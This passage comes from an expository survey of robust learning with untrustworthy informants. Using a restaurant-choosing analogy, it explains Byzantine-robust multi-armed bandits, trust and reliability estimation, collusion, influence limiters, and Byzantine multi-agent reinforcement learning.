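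The bound doesn't require an honest majority. With 10,000 restaurants, 10 honest diners and 1,000 liars, the factor is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000, a fifth of the single-agent figure, although the liars outnumber the honest diners a hundred to one. A median would be unreliable at that ratio. However, at least one honest diner must have the best restaurant among her sticky arms, so the diners need a rough idea of how many of them are honest when they divide up the restaurants.

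The constants reduce the advantage considerably. When all the gaps equal Δ and blocks end at t², the full bound is

4a·(3(m + 2) + S + 1)·(ln T)/Δ + C

where S is the number of sticky arms and C doesn't depend on T. In the example, the bracket comes to 21, while a single agent has 99 inferior arms. If each diner draws her sticky arms at random instead of receiving a planned share, she needs 15 of them for a 95% chance that somebody has the best restaurant, and the bracket rises to 31. The theorem also needs a larger a than UCB1 does. Zhu and colleagues point out that if every agent explores all the arms herself, the blocking bound is therefore worse than that of UCB1. With a = 4, the coefficient of (ln T)/Δ is 336 for planned shares and 496 for random ones, and UCB1 on its own has 792. The twelvefold advantage has shrunk to about twofold.

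C is a more serious problem because its first term alone exceeds 10⁴⁰ dinners for a gap of 0.1, five sticky arms and the settings used in the simulations. The theorem therefore shows what happens eventually, but only experiments can show whether blocking helps within a realistic time.

### Early, intermediate and late dinners

The proof divides time into three regimes. In the early regime, the diners haven't eaten out enough to tell good restaurants from bad, so they give poor tips and block one another. If one diner blocks another at phase j, just before everyone's estimates settle, the block ends by phase j², and news of the best restaurant can then spread. The expected length of this regime doesn't depend on T, so C includes all the regret from it.

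The intermediate regime runs from then until dinner T^(1/K). All the honest diners know the best restaurant by now, but the number of false tips that a liar can fit into this period grows without limit as T grows, though very slowly. Vial and colleagues simply assume that the liars make each diner test every restaurant in town. Testing K restaurants over so short a period costs K·log(T^(1/K))/Δ, which equals log T/Δ, no more than the cost of testing one bad restaurant over the whole period. (For a million dinners and 100 restaurants, T^(1/K) is about 1.15, so in practice this regime is empty.)

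In the late regime, a diner blocks anyone who recommends a restaurant other than the best. With 100 restaurants, a liar can get false tips through at dinners T^(1/100), T^(2/100), T^(4/100) and so on up to T^(64/100), which makes seven tips however large T is. Ruling out a restaurant up to dinner t adds about (log t)/Δ to regret. Each tip's dinner number is the square of the one before, which doubles the logarithm, so each tip adds about twice as much regret as the previous one. The last adds at most (log T)/Δ, and all seven together add at most about twice that. Each liar therefore adds about as much regret as a fixed number of extra restaurants, which is why m appears in the bound.

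### What happened in simulations

Vial and colleagues simulated 25 honest and 10 malicious agents with 100 arms. The best arm gave a reward 95% of the time, the next best 85%, and the rest between 0 and 85%. The malicious agents either recommended arms at random or used private information to recommend the inferior arm that the honest agent had tried least. Over 50 trials, agents who used blocking had less than half the regret of those who used the earlier method. The blocking agents' regret was closer to that of agents who knew from the start whom to ignore than to that of agents who never communicated. The earlier method did only slightly better than no communication. When the malicious agents used private information, agents who used the earlier method sometimes dropped the best arm after tens of thousands of plays, because they had temporarily played a neglected arm more. Results were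 similar with 15 malicious agents and arms that represented films, whose average rewards came from real ratings.

Blocking can therefore help long before the theorem guarantees that it will. However, these simulations used the complete network that the theorem assumes, and the rule depends heavily on the network being complete.

### When agents can reach only their neighbours

Most people hear from only a few others. Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, construct a case where the blocking rule fails almost completely under this restriction. The honest agents are arranged in a line, and each can talk only to the agents on either side and to one malicious agent, which is connected to them all.

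Suppose there are eight diners in a line. Diners 5 to 8 know only bad restaurants, and the best one is known only in the other half of the line. At phase 256, the liar tells diner 6 about a mediocre restaurant. Diner 5 then recommends one of his bad ones to her, and because it is worse than the mediocre one, she blocks him until about phase 66,600. When that block ends, the liar tells diner 7 about a slightly better mediocre restaurant, so diner 6's next tip disappoints diner 7, who blocks her until about phase 4.4 billion. Diner 8 then blocks diner 7 until about phase 2 × 10¹⁹. News of the best restaurant can't pass a blocked link, and each time a block ends, another starts one place further along the line.

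The diners choose whom to ask at random, so the liar needs some luck. But as n grows, his chance of success shrinks much more slowly than the delay grows. The regret of the last agent in the line is almost proportional to T until T reaches about exp(exp(n/3)), so she learns almost nothing for most of that time. By comparison, an ordinary rumour travels the line in time of order n. Testing the liar's recommendations wouldn't expose him, because the ones that trigger blocks are better than anything the recipient knew before.

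Under the revised rule, a diner blocks someone only if she has visited the restaurant he recommended too rarely and her own favourite has not changed for some time. In the attack, every block came just after the liar had given someone a new favourite, so the second condition would have prevented those blocks. Honest neighbours also eventually stop blocking one another. If a diner has had the same favourite for a long time, an honest neighbour will have asked her about it by then. The next restaurant he recommends will be about as good as her favourite, so she will visit it often enough not to block him.

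With this rule, agent i has regret of order

(dᵢ + K/n)·log T/Δ

plus a term that doesn't depend on T, where dᵢ is the number of malicious agents directly connected to her. A thousand liars elsewhere in the network make no difference to her in the long run, provided the honest agents form a connected network without them. The fixed term is also much smaller. For the earlier example with a gap of 0.1, and ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, it falls from about 4 × 10²¹ to about a million.

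Vial and colleagues repeated the simulations on random networks where each pair of agents had a link with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/4. As links became rarer, the original rule did worse than no blocking, and against the better-informed liars it eventually did worse than no communication. The revised rule beat both no blocking and no communication at every density. On the complete network, the original rule did somewhat better than the revised one because it blocks liars sooner and information can pass directly between any two agents. The theorem's thresholds were too cautious in practice, so the simulations used others, to which the proof doesn't strictly apply.

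### Sharing estimates as well as names

A diner who shares only a restaurant's name passes on little of what she has learned about it. If she also shares her averages, her friends can rule out bad restaurants with fewer dinners of their own, but they are again relying on numbers that others may have invented. In the method of Zhu and colleagues, neighbours exchange their averages and visit counts, and everyone knows an upper limit f on how many Byzantine neighbours anyone has.

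Suppose f is 1 and a diner has eaten at the Lantern 40 times, with an average of 0.60. Four neighbours report averages of 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.05, from 50, 60, 45 and 1,000 visits respectively.

She first applies a *consistency filter*, which removes neighbours who have tried the restaurant much less than she has. With a tolerance r of 1.5, she keeps anyone whose number of visits, multiplied by 1.5, is at least 40, so all four stay. Next she discards the highest and lowest averages, 0.63 and 0.05. She averages the remaining two with her own, which gives 0.597. The liar gained nothing by claiming 1,000 visits, because she uses the counts only to filter neighbours, not to weight their averages. If 2f or fewer neighbours had passed the filter, she would have used only her own data.

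The combined estimate is more reliable than her own average, so she can explore less. Her UCB bonus becomes √(2g·ln t / s), where s is still her own number of visits. If b neighbours remain after trimming,

g = r/4 + r/(4(b + 1)) + 1/(b + 1)²

Here b = 2 and g is about 0.61, so the bonus is 22% smaller than in UCB1, where g = 1. The regret bound for each arm is 8g·(ln T)/Δ plus a constant, where g is taken at its highest value over time. Since g never exceeds 1, an honest agent's bound is never worse than it would be if she learned alone, however few neighbours she has.

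For the honest agents to do better as a group, Zhu and colleagues require everyone to have at least 3f + 1 neighbours. The honest agent who has tried a given arm least then has at least 2f + 1 honest neighbours. All of them have tried the arm at least as often as she has, so they pass the consistency filter, and at least one report remains after the trimming and improves her estimate.

Trimming leaves no lasting error here, unlike in the previous section. Any false average that survives trimming lies between two honest ones. As the honest agents keep eating at the Lantern, their averages converge on the same true value, so the liars can distort the estimate less and less. This works because agents share averages of their own dinners. If they shared their combined estimates instead, the bias from one round would enter the next and build up.

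However, g never falls below 1/4, so even a thousand neighbours reduce the bound by at most a factor of four. In simulations with five agents, one of them Byzantine, the honest agents did better than they would have alone, even without 3f + 1 neighbours each. With ten agents and links that changed over time, the honest agents sometimes did worse than they would have alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a possible gap between their theory and practice.

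Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, obtain a benefit that keeps growing with the number of neighbours. Their agents work in long epochs and exchange data only at the end of each. During an epoch, neighbours divide the exploration of every arm between them, trying an arm less often the worse it looked in the epoch before. They then discard reports based on too few trials, trim the extremes and average the rest. If at most a fraction α of anyone's neighbours is Byzantine, with α below one half, the main part of an honest agent's regret is of order

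(1/(1 − 2α))·Σ (ln T)²/(v·Δₖ)

where v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood among hers and those of her neighbours. Apart from the factor 1/(1 − 2α), the Byzantine agents have no effect on this term. The number of messages grows only with ln T, while the agents of Zhu and colleagues send messages after every play.

The squared logarithm offsets some of the gain. Ignoring constants, with 50,000 plays (ln T ≈ 10.8) and a fifth of the neighbours Byzantine, this term is smaller than the (ln T)/Δₖ of an agent working alone only when v exceeds 18. Hu and colleagues tested the method on a small network with two Byzantine agents. It did better than the method of Zhu and colleagues, but a good algorithm without any communication did about as well. Hu and colleagues think the network may have been too small for collaboration to help, which is consistent with the calculation above. The best known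 lower bound has ln T instead of (ln T)², and it is not known whether any method can reach it.

Hu and colleagues also consider an adversary who tampers with the rewards themselves, as a restaurant might by cooking specially for known reviewers. Testing is then no longer reliable, because the learner can't judge a restaurant by her own dinners. If the adversary can reach more than a fraction α of an agent's neighbours, her regret rises by order C/((1 − 2α)·v), where C is now the total amount of tampering and v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network. In experiments where the adversary could reach everybody, regret under Zhu and colleagues' method grew almost in proportion to time.

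### Arms that resemble one another

In the setting so far, a dinner at the Lantern gives the agents no information about the Harbour. In a *linear bandit*, each arm has d known features, such as price, distance and spiciness, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The agents don't know the weights, but they are the same for every arm, so a dinner at one restaurant also gives information about the others.

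Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, study M such agents who report to a trusted server, with a fraction α of them adversarial. In each phase, the server divides up the exploration so that a given number of dinners is as informative as possible about all the restaurants still in contention. Each agent sends back an estimate of the weights. The server combines the estimates robustly, allows a wider margin of error to cover possible lies, and eliminates the restaurants that are clearly worse even so. Each honest agent's regret is then of order

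(α + 1/√M)·√(d·T)

up to logarithmic factors. It grows with √T because the bound covers all possible gaps between arms, including gaps too small to detect in T plays.

An agent working alone has regret of order √(dT). With 100 agents and no adversaries, the factor multiplying √(dT) falls to 0.1. If a tenth of the agents are adversarial, the factor is 0.2 with 100 agents and still 0.11 with 10,000. When a fraction α of the agents are adversarial, adding agents beyond about 1/α² barely reduces regret. Mitra and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of order α√T.

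A rough calculation shows where this loss comes from. After t plays, an honest agent's estimate is typically off by about 1/√t. If a fraction α of the agents all shade their reports by that much in the same direction, they look ordinary but move the combined estimate by about α/√t, so the server can't reliably distinguish arms that differ by less than that. Losing α/√t at each play adds up to about 2α√T over T plays. The loss per play still shrinks towards zero, because as honest estimates become more precise, misleading agents must shade their reports by less to look ordinary.

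### When honest agents face different arms

All these results assume that each arm gives every honest agent the same average reward. *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) drops this assumption. The arms are items, and a server tries to find the most popular one overall, but each client's average reward for an item differs from the overall average by a fixed random amount.

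Their estimator is a *median of means*. The server puts the clients into groups, averages the reports within each group, and takes the median of these averages. Larger groups smooth out more of the differences between clients, but one liar can spoil a group's average, and the median is reliable only if most groups have no liars. If a tenth of the clients lie, a group can therefore have at most four members. With 100 clients, that makes 25 groups, and the ten liars can spoil ten of them. If the liars all report very high numbers, the median is the 13th lowest of the 15 honest group averages. When clients' tastes have a standard deviation of 0.1, this median is typically about 0.05 too high. The error is the same with 1,000 clients and 100 liars.

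The server therefore cannot guarantee that it will eliminate arms that are worse than the best by less than a certain margin, however many clients it recruits and however long they play. Demirel and colleagues prove that regret is logarithmic, but they count only losses beyond this margin. If an item is 0.04 worse than the best and the margin is 0.05, the server may offer it forever, and the measured regret will be zero. The size of the margin depends on the estimator, but no estimator can remove this kind of error, as the example with scores of 0, 0 and 1 showed.

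Demirel and colleagues want one answer for everybody. The newcomer only wants to know where she herself should eat, so she needs to know how blocking treats a sincere reviewer whose tastes differ from hers. None of the simulations above tested this. Even the film experiment took its ratings from users of the same age, gender and occupation, and then gave every honest agent the same averages. But it follows from the rule that she can't tell such a reviewer from a spammer. The lover of hot food recommends his favourite restaurant, she tries it and prefers another, and she blocks him until dinner t². When the block ends he recommends it again, and she blocks him until t⁴.

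This does her little direct harm. The theorem allows malicious agents to do anything, including follow the same algorithm with different tastes, so he counts towards m. If six of ten reviewers love hot food and the other four share her tastes, then n is five, including her, and m is six. With 100 restaurants, the factor is 6 + 20 = 26 instead of 100. Shared estimates would not help her here, because she would have to count the six as Byzantine, and the method of Zhu and colleagues would then require 19 neighbours when she has only ten.

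She does have to know how few people share her tastes. If all eleven diners divide up the town equally, each tries about ten restaurants, and the five like-minded ones cover only about half the town. Her best restaurant may be in the other half, tested only by people who have no reason to recommend it. On a sparse network, like-minded diners may also be connected only through people with other tastes, who pass on their own favourites instead of hers.

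When she blocks the lover of hot food, she also loses the chance to ask him how spicy the dishes are. He blocks her in turn, and if nobody else shares his tastes, he has to explore all 100 restaurants alone. The revised rule would only postpone this, since she would still visit his favourite too rarely once she had settled on her own. Her blocklist records whose favourites have disappointed her, so a website that banned everyone on it would ban him along with the spammers.

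## Estimating how reliable each informant is

The lover of hot food could still be useful to the newcomer. If she nearly always dislikes the restaurants he praises, she can treat his praise as a warning, which she would lose by putting him on a blocklist. To use his praise this way, she needs to know how often his verdicts match hers.

An informant's *reliability* is the statistical link between his reports and the learner's own payoff. If the report is just "good" or "bad", we can describe reliability by the probability p that the report agrees with what the learner would find for herself. The same reviewer may have a p of 0.1 for the newcomer and 0.9 for someone who shares his tastes. The definition doesn't include his motives or any confidence he expresses (a later section discusses the confidence that language models state).

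### The weight of a yes or a no

Suppose the newcomer thinks at first that the Lantern is equally likely to be good or bad for her. A reviewer with reliability p then calls it good. He would do so with probability p if it were good and 1 − p if it were bad, so by Bayes' rule her odds rise from 1 to p/(1 − p). If he had called it bad, they would have become (1 − p)/p. When reviewers make their errors independently, she can multiply these factors together, or equivalently add their logarithms:

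log-odds that the Lantern is good = Σ uᵢ·log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

where uᵢ is +1 if reviewer i says "good" and −1 if he says "bad". She should go if the sum is positive. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, cite this as the rule most likely to give the right verdict. (They halve every weight, which doesn't change the sign of the sum.)

A reviewer with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, one with 0.6 has 0.41, one with 0.5 has 0, and one with 0.1 has −2.20. The first outweighs five reviewers together who are each right 60% of the time. If the reviewer with p = 0.9 calls the Lantern good and the reviewers with 0.6 and 0.1 call it bad, two of the three are against it, but the weighted sum is 2.20 − 0.41 + 2.20 = 3.99, or odds of 54 to 1 in its favour.

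A consistent opponent therefore informs her as much as an equally consistent friend. Ghosh and colleagues measure how informative a rater is by his *competence*, (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 for both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. This symmetry holds only when there are two possible answers. If an opponent is asked which of ten restaurants is best and always answers wrongly, his answer rules out one restaurant and raises the chance of each of the others only from 1/10 to 1/9.

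More seriously, a strategic opponent can change his behaviour. If he notices that the newcomer does the opposite of what he says, he can start telling the truth. His p is now 0.9, but she still gives him a weight of −2.20, so his true reports mislead her as much as a friend's would help her. When she corrects the weight, he can switch back. If both keep adjusting, he does best to write at random, which makes his correct weight zero. Inversion is safe only when an informant's errors don't depend on how the learner uses his reports, as with a sincere reviewer whose tastes are the opposite of hers, or a program that has swapped two labels.

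### Reliability without an answer key

The newcomer can estimate p by eating at restaurants that the reviewer has already judged, but checking one reviewer this way takes many dinners. After 40 dinners, her estimate for a reviewer with p = 0.9 would typically still be off by about 0.05.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers, as when several clinicians assess the same patients. A learner can start by taking the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer. She counts how often each informant agrees with these answers, uses the counts to weight each informant, and recalculates the answers with those weights. She repeats the process with the new answers until the results stop changing.

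This can work because reliable informants agree with one another more often than unreliable ones do. Take three reviewers who make independent errors, and let aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If the newcomer multiplies the votes of reviewers i and j, coded as +1 and −1, the average product over many restaurants will be close to aᵢaⱼ. Suppose the averages are 0.48 for reviewers 1 and 2, 0.16 for 1 and 3, and 0.12 for 2 and 3. Then

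a₁² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64

so a₁ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9. The other two reviewers have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. She has learned all this without eating anywhere.

However, a₁ could also be −0.8. The reliabilities would then be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and every restaurant that seemed good would be bad. The reviews are equally consistent with most reviewers being truthful and with most of them lying, and more reviews can't settle which is true. A learner who starts from the majority verdict is assuming that most reviewers are truthful.

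Ghosh and colleagues show that one trusted rater is enough to break the tie, provided that she is right more than half the time. They wanted to find spam among comments on websites, where users vote each comment up or down. Let U be a table of these votes, coded as +1 and −1, with a row for each comment and a column for each of n raters. Multiplying U by its transpose gives a matrix that shows how similarly the raters treated each pair of comments. Its expected value is

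κ·qqᵀ + (n − κ)·I

where q lists the true quality of each comment as +1 or −1, κ is the raters' total competence, and I is the identity matrix. The top eigenvector of this matrix, the direction in which it stretches vectors most, is q. The program computes the top eigenvector for the actual votes, takes the sign of each entry as its verdict, and reverses all the verdicts if the trusted rater disagrees with most of them.

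The method works without knowing how accurate the trusted rater is, but a less accurate one has to rate more comments. For a 5% risk of failure, one of the theorem's conditions requires about 880 comments from a rater who is right 60% of the time, and about 55 from one who is right 90% of the time. The theorem also requires many raters. When its conditions hold, with n raters, T comments and an average competence of κ̄, the share of wrong verdicts is at most of order √(log n/(κ̄n)) + 1/(κ̄T). In simulations the method was accurate with far fewer raters and comments than the theorem requires.

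The model assumes that a comment is spam for everyone or for no one. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish this from recommendation, where people's opinions differ. If six of ten reviewers judge restaurants by how hot the food is, the top eigenvector may mainly describe hotness, because most of them agree about that. A trusted rater who shares the newcomer's tastes can't correct this, since her ratings are used only to choose between the pattern and its reverse. If she agrees with both about half the time, the pattern probably has little to do with what the newcomer wants.

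### Raters who collude

Since the method treats agreement as a sign of reliability, raters can appear reliable by agreeing on false votes. Ghosh and colleagues prove that b colluding raters can add at most about 6b/κ_g to the share of wrong verdicts, where κ_g is the honest raters' total competence. With 1,000 honest raters who are each right 80% of the time, κ_g is 360, so ten colluders can add at most about 17 percentage points. With 60 colluders, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the error.

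A simple attack shows why the honest raters' competence matters more than their number. Ten colluders all submit the same random list of verdicts. In the matrix, their identical columns have the same effect as a group of raters with a total competence of 10. A hundred honest raters who are each right 60% of the time have a total competence of only 4. With enough comments, the top eigenvector will follow the colluders' list, and the program will do no better than chance. A plain majority vote on the same ratings would be right about nine times in ten. The trusted rater would agree with only about half of the program's verdicts, which should alert the learner, but the algorithm doesn't include this check.

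### Learning from where others eat

We can learn something from where a diner eats even if he never writes a review. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner who sees which arms other agents choose but not what rewards they get. She doesn't know whether they are competent or share her goals, so she has to judge them against her own experience.

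She starts from her *Thompson sampling* policy π_TS, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given her data so far. She also estimates the policy π̂ᵢ of every other agent i from its choices, giving more weight to recent ones. For each agent she then looks for the policy π that minimises the *free energy*

F(i, π) = c·D(π‖π_TS) + H(π) + D(π‖π̂ᵢ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. H is entropy, a measure of randomness, and the constant c sets how much her own experience counts. The best policy is therefore close to what she believes, close to what agent i does, and not very random. It has a simple form:

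π̃ᵢ(a) = π_TS(a)·π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σ π_TS(a)·π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c)

and the sum runs over the arms. Its free energy is −c·log Zᵢ, so she follows the agent with the largest Z. She also calculates a Z for herself, with π_TS in place of π̂ᵢ, and if hers is the largest she simply uses π_TS.

Suppose the newcomer gives the Lantern a 50% chance of being the best of three restaurants, the Harbour 30% and the Mill 20%. One diner always eats at the Lantern, another always eats at the Mill, and a third chooses at random. Mirzaei and colleagues use c = 0.5 and mix 15% of random choice into each estimated policy, which gives these values:

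| Agent | Lantern | Harbour | Mill | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern regular | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.406 |
| Mill regular | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.164 |
| Random diner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| Newcomer herself | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.160 |

She follows the Lantern regular and goes there almost every time. If he left town, she would follow the Mill regular, although she thinks the Mill is unlikely to be best. A few bad dinners there would lower its probability, and she would go back to her own judgement. This rule therefore favours people with fixed habits, and she relies on her own dinners to find out which habits are bad for her.

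The main tests used ten arms. The best gave a reward 90% of the time, the next best 70%, and the worst 5%. Mirzaei and colleagues first paired the learner with a single agent that always chose the best arm, always chose the second best, chose at random, or always chose the worst. They call the last an opponent. When the other agent was unhelpful, the learner soon did about as well as ordinary Thompson sampling, while TUCB, an earlier method that assumes other agents choose well on average, did badly. But TUCB generally did better when the other agent was optimal, because it began relying on that agent sooner. Watching another agent that was still learning also helped, even if that agent used a weaker learning method than Thompson sampling.

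The learner could also pick out the one useful agent in a group with three opponents and two random agents. In another test, one agent gradually changed from optimal to random over 1,000 plays while a second did the reverse, and the learner switched from the first to the second.

A learner can also benefit from agents who choose from different sets of arms. Mirzaei and colleagues tested three agents that could each use only three of the ten arms, with no overlap. Only one could use the learner's best arm. The learner found that agent and reduced her regret substantially in the first 200 plays, while TUCB and a similar method gained little because they treated all three agents as if they were working on her problem. In the same way, the newcomer could learn from a vegetarian who visits only three restaurants.

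These opponents never reacted to the learner, so the tests don't show what would happen with an agent who behaved well until the learner began to follow him. The learner also ignores the opponent who always picks the worst arm, though she could have learned from him to avoid that arm. Mirzaei and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method needs improvement when every other agent's favourite arm is inferior for the learner. They tuned their own method's settings by search but took those of the rival methods from earlier papers, which may have favoured their method.

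The paper's theorem proves that the learner eventually finds the optimal policy, but not how quickly. The abstract claims logarithmic regret, but the proof adds a small constant to every arm's probability to keep the learner exploring. If that constant never shrinks, she keeps choosing bad arms at a fixed rate, and her regret eventually grows in proportion to time.

### Earning trust and then abusing it

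A spammer can write honest reviews for a year and then lie about the one restaurant that pays him. If he has been right 99% of the time, his weight is 4.60, enough to outvote three honest reviewers who are each right 80% of the time and have a weight of 1.39.

One remedy is to limit the weights. Ghosh and colleagues restrict each estimated reliability to a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. The spammer's weight then can't exceed 2.20, so he can outvote one of those honest reviewers but not two. They prove that if attackers are a small enough fraction of raters, the chance of a wrong verdict on their target still falls exponentially as the number of honest raters grows, even if the attackers collude.

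The learner can also let trust depend mostly on recent experience. In *Peer Learning*, Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) trained groups of agents that each worked on a separate copy of the same task and asked one another what to do next. After following a peer's advice, an agent updated its trust in that peer using the reward it received plus an estimate of the rewards to come. The latest experience had a weight of 0.99, so earlier experience barely affected trust.

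They tested a combination of this score and two related ones in a grid where agents earned a reward only on reaching a goal, and one adviser always sent the others away from it. A bad step brought no immediate penalty, so the agents could detect the adviser only through their estimates of future reward. They learned to ignore it and still did better than an agent training alone. But the adviser was hostile from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could detect one that turned hostile after earning their trust. When every agent was honest, the trust scores made little difference. On four simulated robot tasks, groups using various trust scores averaged between 62.6 and 68.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65.0 for agents that chose among the suggestions at random and 59.7 for an agent training alone.

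Resnick and Sami introduced a remedy for the patient spammer in 2007 and describe it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Their *influence limiter* tracks each reviewer's credit. When a reviewer changes the prediction of how much the newcomer will like a restaurant, and she later rates it, he gains credit if his change made the prediction more accurate and loses credit if it made it less accurate. His next review can do no more harm than his credit so far plus a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system must withstand and c is the total damage it will accept from them.

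For example, suppose the allowance is 0.01, errors are squared, and every prediction starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new reviewer can raise his first prediction only to 0.51, because if the newcomer then rates the restaurant 0, the squared error will be 0.26 instead of 0.25. If she rates it 1, his limit rises by about 0.01, which roughly doubles the harm he can risk next time. After four good calls, the limit is about 0.14. If he then tries to raise the Lantern's prediction to 0.90, the limiter stops him at 0.62. If she rates the Lantern 0, he has used up all his influence, and over the five restaurants he has increased her total squared error by only 0.01.

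The spammer can still harm her, but only after helping her almost as much. This holds however many reviewers are dishonest, and a reviewer who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly. The allowance also limits *whitewashing*, where someone with a bad reputation starts again under a new name. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) lists whitewashing among the main threats to such systems, along with fake identities and careless or dishonest feedback. Under the limiter, each new name adds at most c/n to the damage, so n names can do at most c in total.

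The drawback is that early reviews from honest newcomers to the site hardly count. A reviewer's credit roughly doubles with each good call at first, so guarding against a thousand times as many fake identities delays a reviewer who is always right by about ten reviews. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest reviewer is at most of order log(n/c), and that in the worst case no equally robust system can lose less than this order. A learner needs many reviews to tell an informed reviewer from a random guesser, so a system built to withstand unlimited fake identities would have to ignore everyone.

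The limiter counts only the immediate effect of a review on the prediction. Recommendation programs also use reviews to decide which customers have similar tastes, so a false review could distort later predictions without reducing its author's credit. Resnick and Sami left open both this problem and selection bias. Selection bias would arise if a rival falsely called the Harbour bad and the newcomer stayed away, because she would never rate it and he would lose no credit for the lie. Since the guarantee covers total error, he could also gain credit on restaurants she hardly cares about and use it to mislead her about the one that matters most to her.

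### Finding the bad teammate or planning around him

In a team, a bad agent can do harm through its own actions, even if nobody takes its advice. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* studies how several agents learn to act together by trial and error. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) give every agent a hidden type, either ally or adversary. The other agents estimate the probability that it is an adversary, update that estimate as they watch it act, and use it to choose their own actions, so they can cooperate closely with probable allies and avoid depending on probable adversaries.

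Suppose an agent gives a teammate a 10% chance of being an adversary. She expects an ally to carry out his part of the plan 95% of the time and an adversary to do so half the time. If he fails once, the odds that he is an adversary become (0.1/0.9) × (0.5/0.05) = 1.11, a probability of 53%. If he does his part, the probability falls to about 5.5%. These estimates are only as accurate as her assumptions about how adversaries behave, and an adversary who cooperates until the decisive moment will look like an ally.

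Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which each agent acts as well as possible given its current beliefs, while adversaries do as much damage as they can. They prove that such an equilibrium exists and that its policy is, in the long run, at least as good as those of previous approaches. In tests that included the strategy game StarCraft II, their agents learned to work with allies and withstood several kinds of attack.

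Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, seek a plan that does well even if the attacker responds in the worst possible way, without trying to identify the bad agents. A central learner plans an action for every member of the team. An attacker controls a fixed, unknown set of members, sees the plan, and may replace those members' actions. The learner sees her own plan, the reward and the next state, but not what the members did. She gains nothing by randomising the plan if the attacker sees it first, but randomising may be essential if he has to commit before seeing it.

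*Security regret* is the total gap between the best guarantee any plan could offer and the guarantees of the plans she used. Sun and Wang split it into two parts:

security regret = return regret + response gap

Return regret compares the best guarantee with the rewards she actually received. The response gap is the extra harm the attacker could have done to her plans but didn't. Their method keeps expected return regret to order H²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes, H the steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the attacker does. However, the method has to approximately solve a difficult planning problem in every episode, and Sun and Wang don't show that this can be done efficiently.

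They also prove that no method can guarantee a small security regret from these observations alone, because an attacker who holds back reveals nothing about what he could have done. Suppose the newcomer orders dinner every evening from one of two kitchens, and the same courier always brings it. Only one kitchen seals its boxes, and she can't tell which. The courier could spoil any unsealed meal, but he never does. Every dinner is good, so her return regret is zero, but she never learns which kitchen is safe. However she chooses, in at least one of the two possible cases she can expect to order from the unsafe kitchen at least half the time.

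Under Li and colleagues' method, she would trust the courier more after every good dinner, and she would be right to if he were honest. But identifying him correctly wouldn't solve the problem Sun and Wang pose. In their proof, the learner already knows which agent the attacker controls, but she still has to find out which boxes have seals.

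## Guarantees for groups who want the same thing

Suppose 100 people review restaurants in a town, and 20 of them, including the newcomer, are vegetarians with the same tastes. If the 20 knew one another, they could pool their experience and ignore everyone else. But they don't, and the other 80 include people who love meat, people who love hot food and people paid by a restaurant. Most reports are therefore useless or misleading for the newcomer, and no rule can guarantee her a single right answer from the reports alone. Several researchers have responded by trying to guarantee each group of like-minded people nearly what its members could have had if they had known one another from the start, rather than looking for one answer that suits the whole town.

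Christiano (2017), in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, defines the aim as follows. In each round, a program makes a choice for one user, who then reports the loss. Let H be any set of users who report truthfully. The regret of H is

regret(H) = Σ (loss of the program's choice) − min over x of Σ (loss of x)

where both sums run over the rounds that involve a member of H, and x is a fixed strategy, such as always following a particular critic. The bound on this regret must hold for every set H at once. With 100 users there are about 10³⁰ such sets, and nobody tells the program which of them matter.

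The program never has to classify anyone as dishonest. For the vegetarians, H is the 20 of them, and the guarantee holds whatever the other 80 report. A paid reviewer and a sincere lover of hot food are both outside H. The lover of hot food belongs to another set, to which the same guarantee applies, so the newcomer no longer has to count him as either bad or honest, as she did under the rules for combining reports. Paid reviewers form a set too, but this does her no harm, because their guarantee covers only the choices the program makes for them.

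The guarantee applies to the group's total loss, so one member can do worse than the others. It is also only as good as the best strategy the members could have shared.

### Following one other person

Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, pursued this aim for bandit problems. In their model, the honest users fall into coalitions whose members can expect the same quality from the same resource at the same time. All other users may be Byzantine. The honest users needn't be a majority, but they must make up a constant fraction of the community, so their share can't shrink towards zero as the community grows.

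Quality may change over time. A summary of a talk on this work, also called *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, describes an eBay seller who delivers perfectly in some sales and withholds the goods in others, while an accomplice praises him.

In the method described in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016), each user learns either a good arm or one other user to follow, who may also be following someone else. If one vegetarian discovers that the Mill is good, a second can follow her and a third can follow the second. The third finds a good restaurant without exploring the town, though she first has to find a person worth following.

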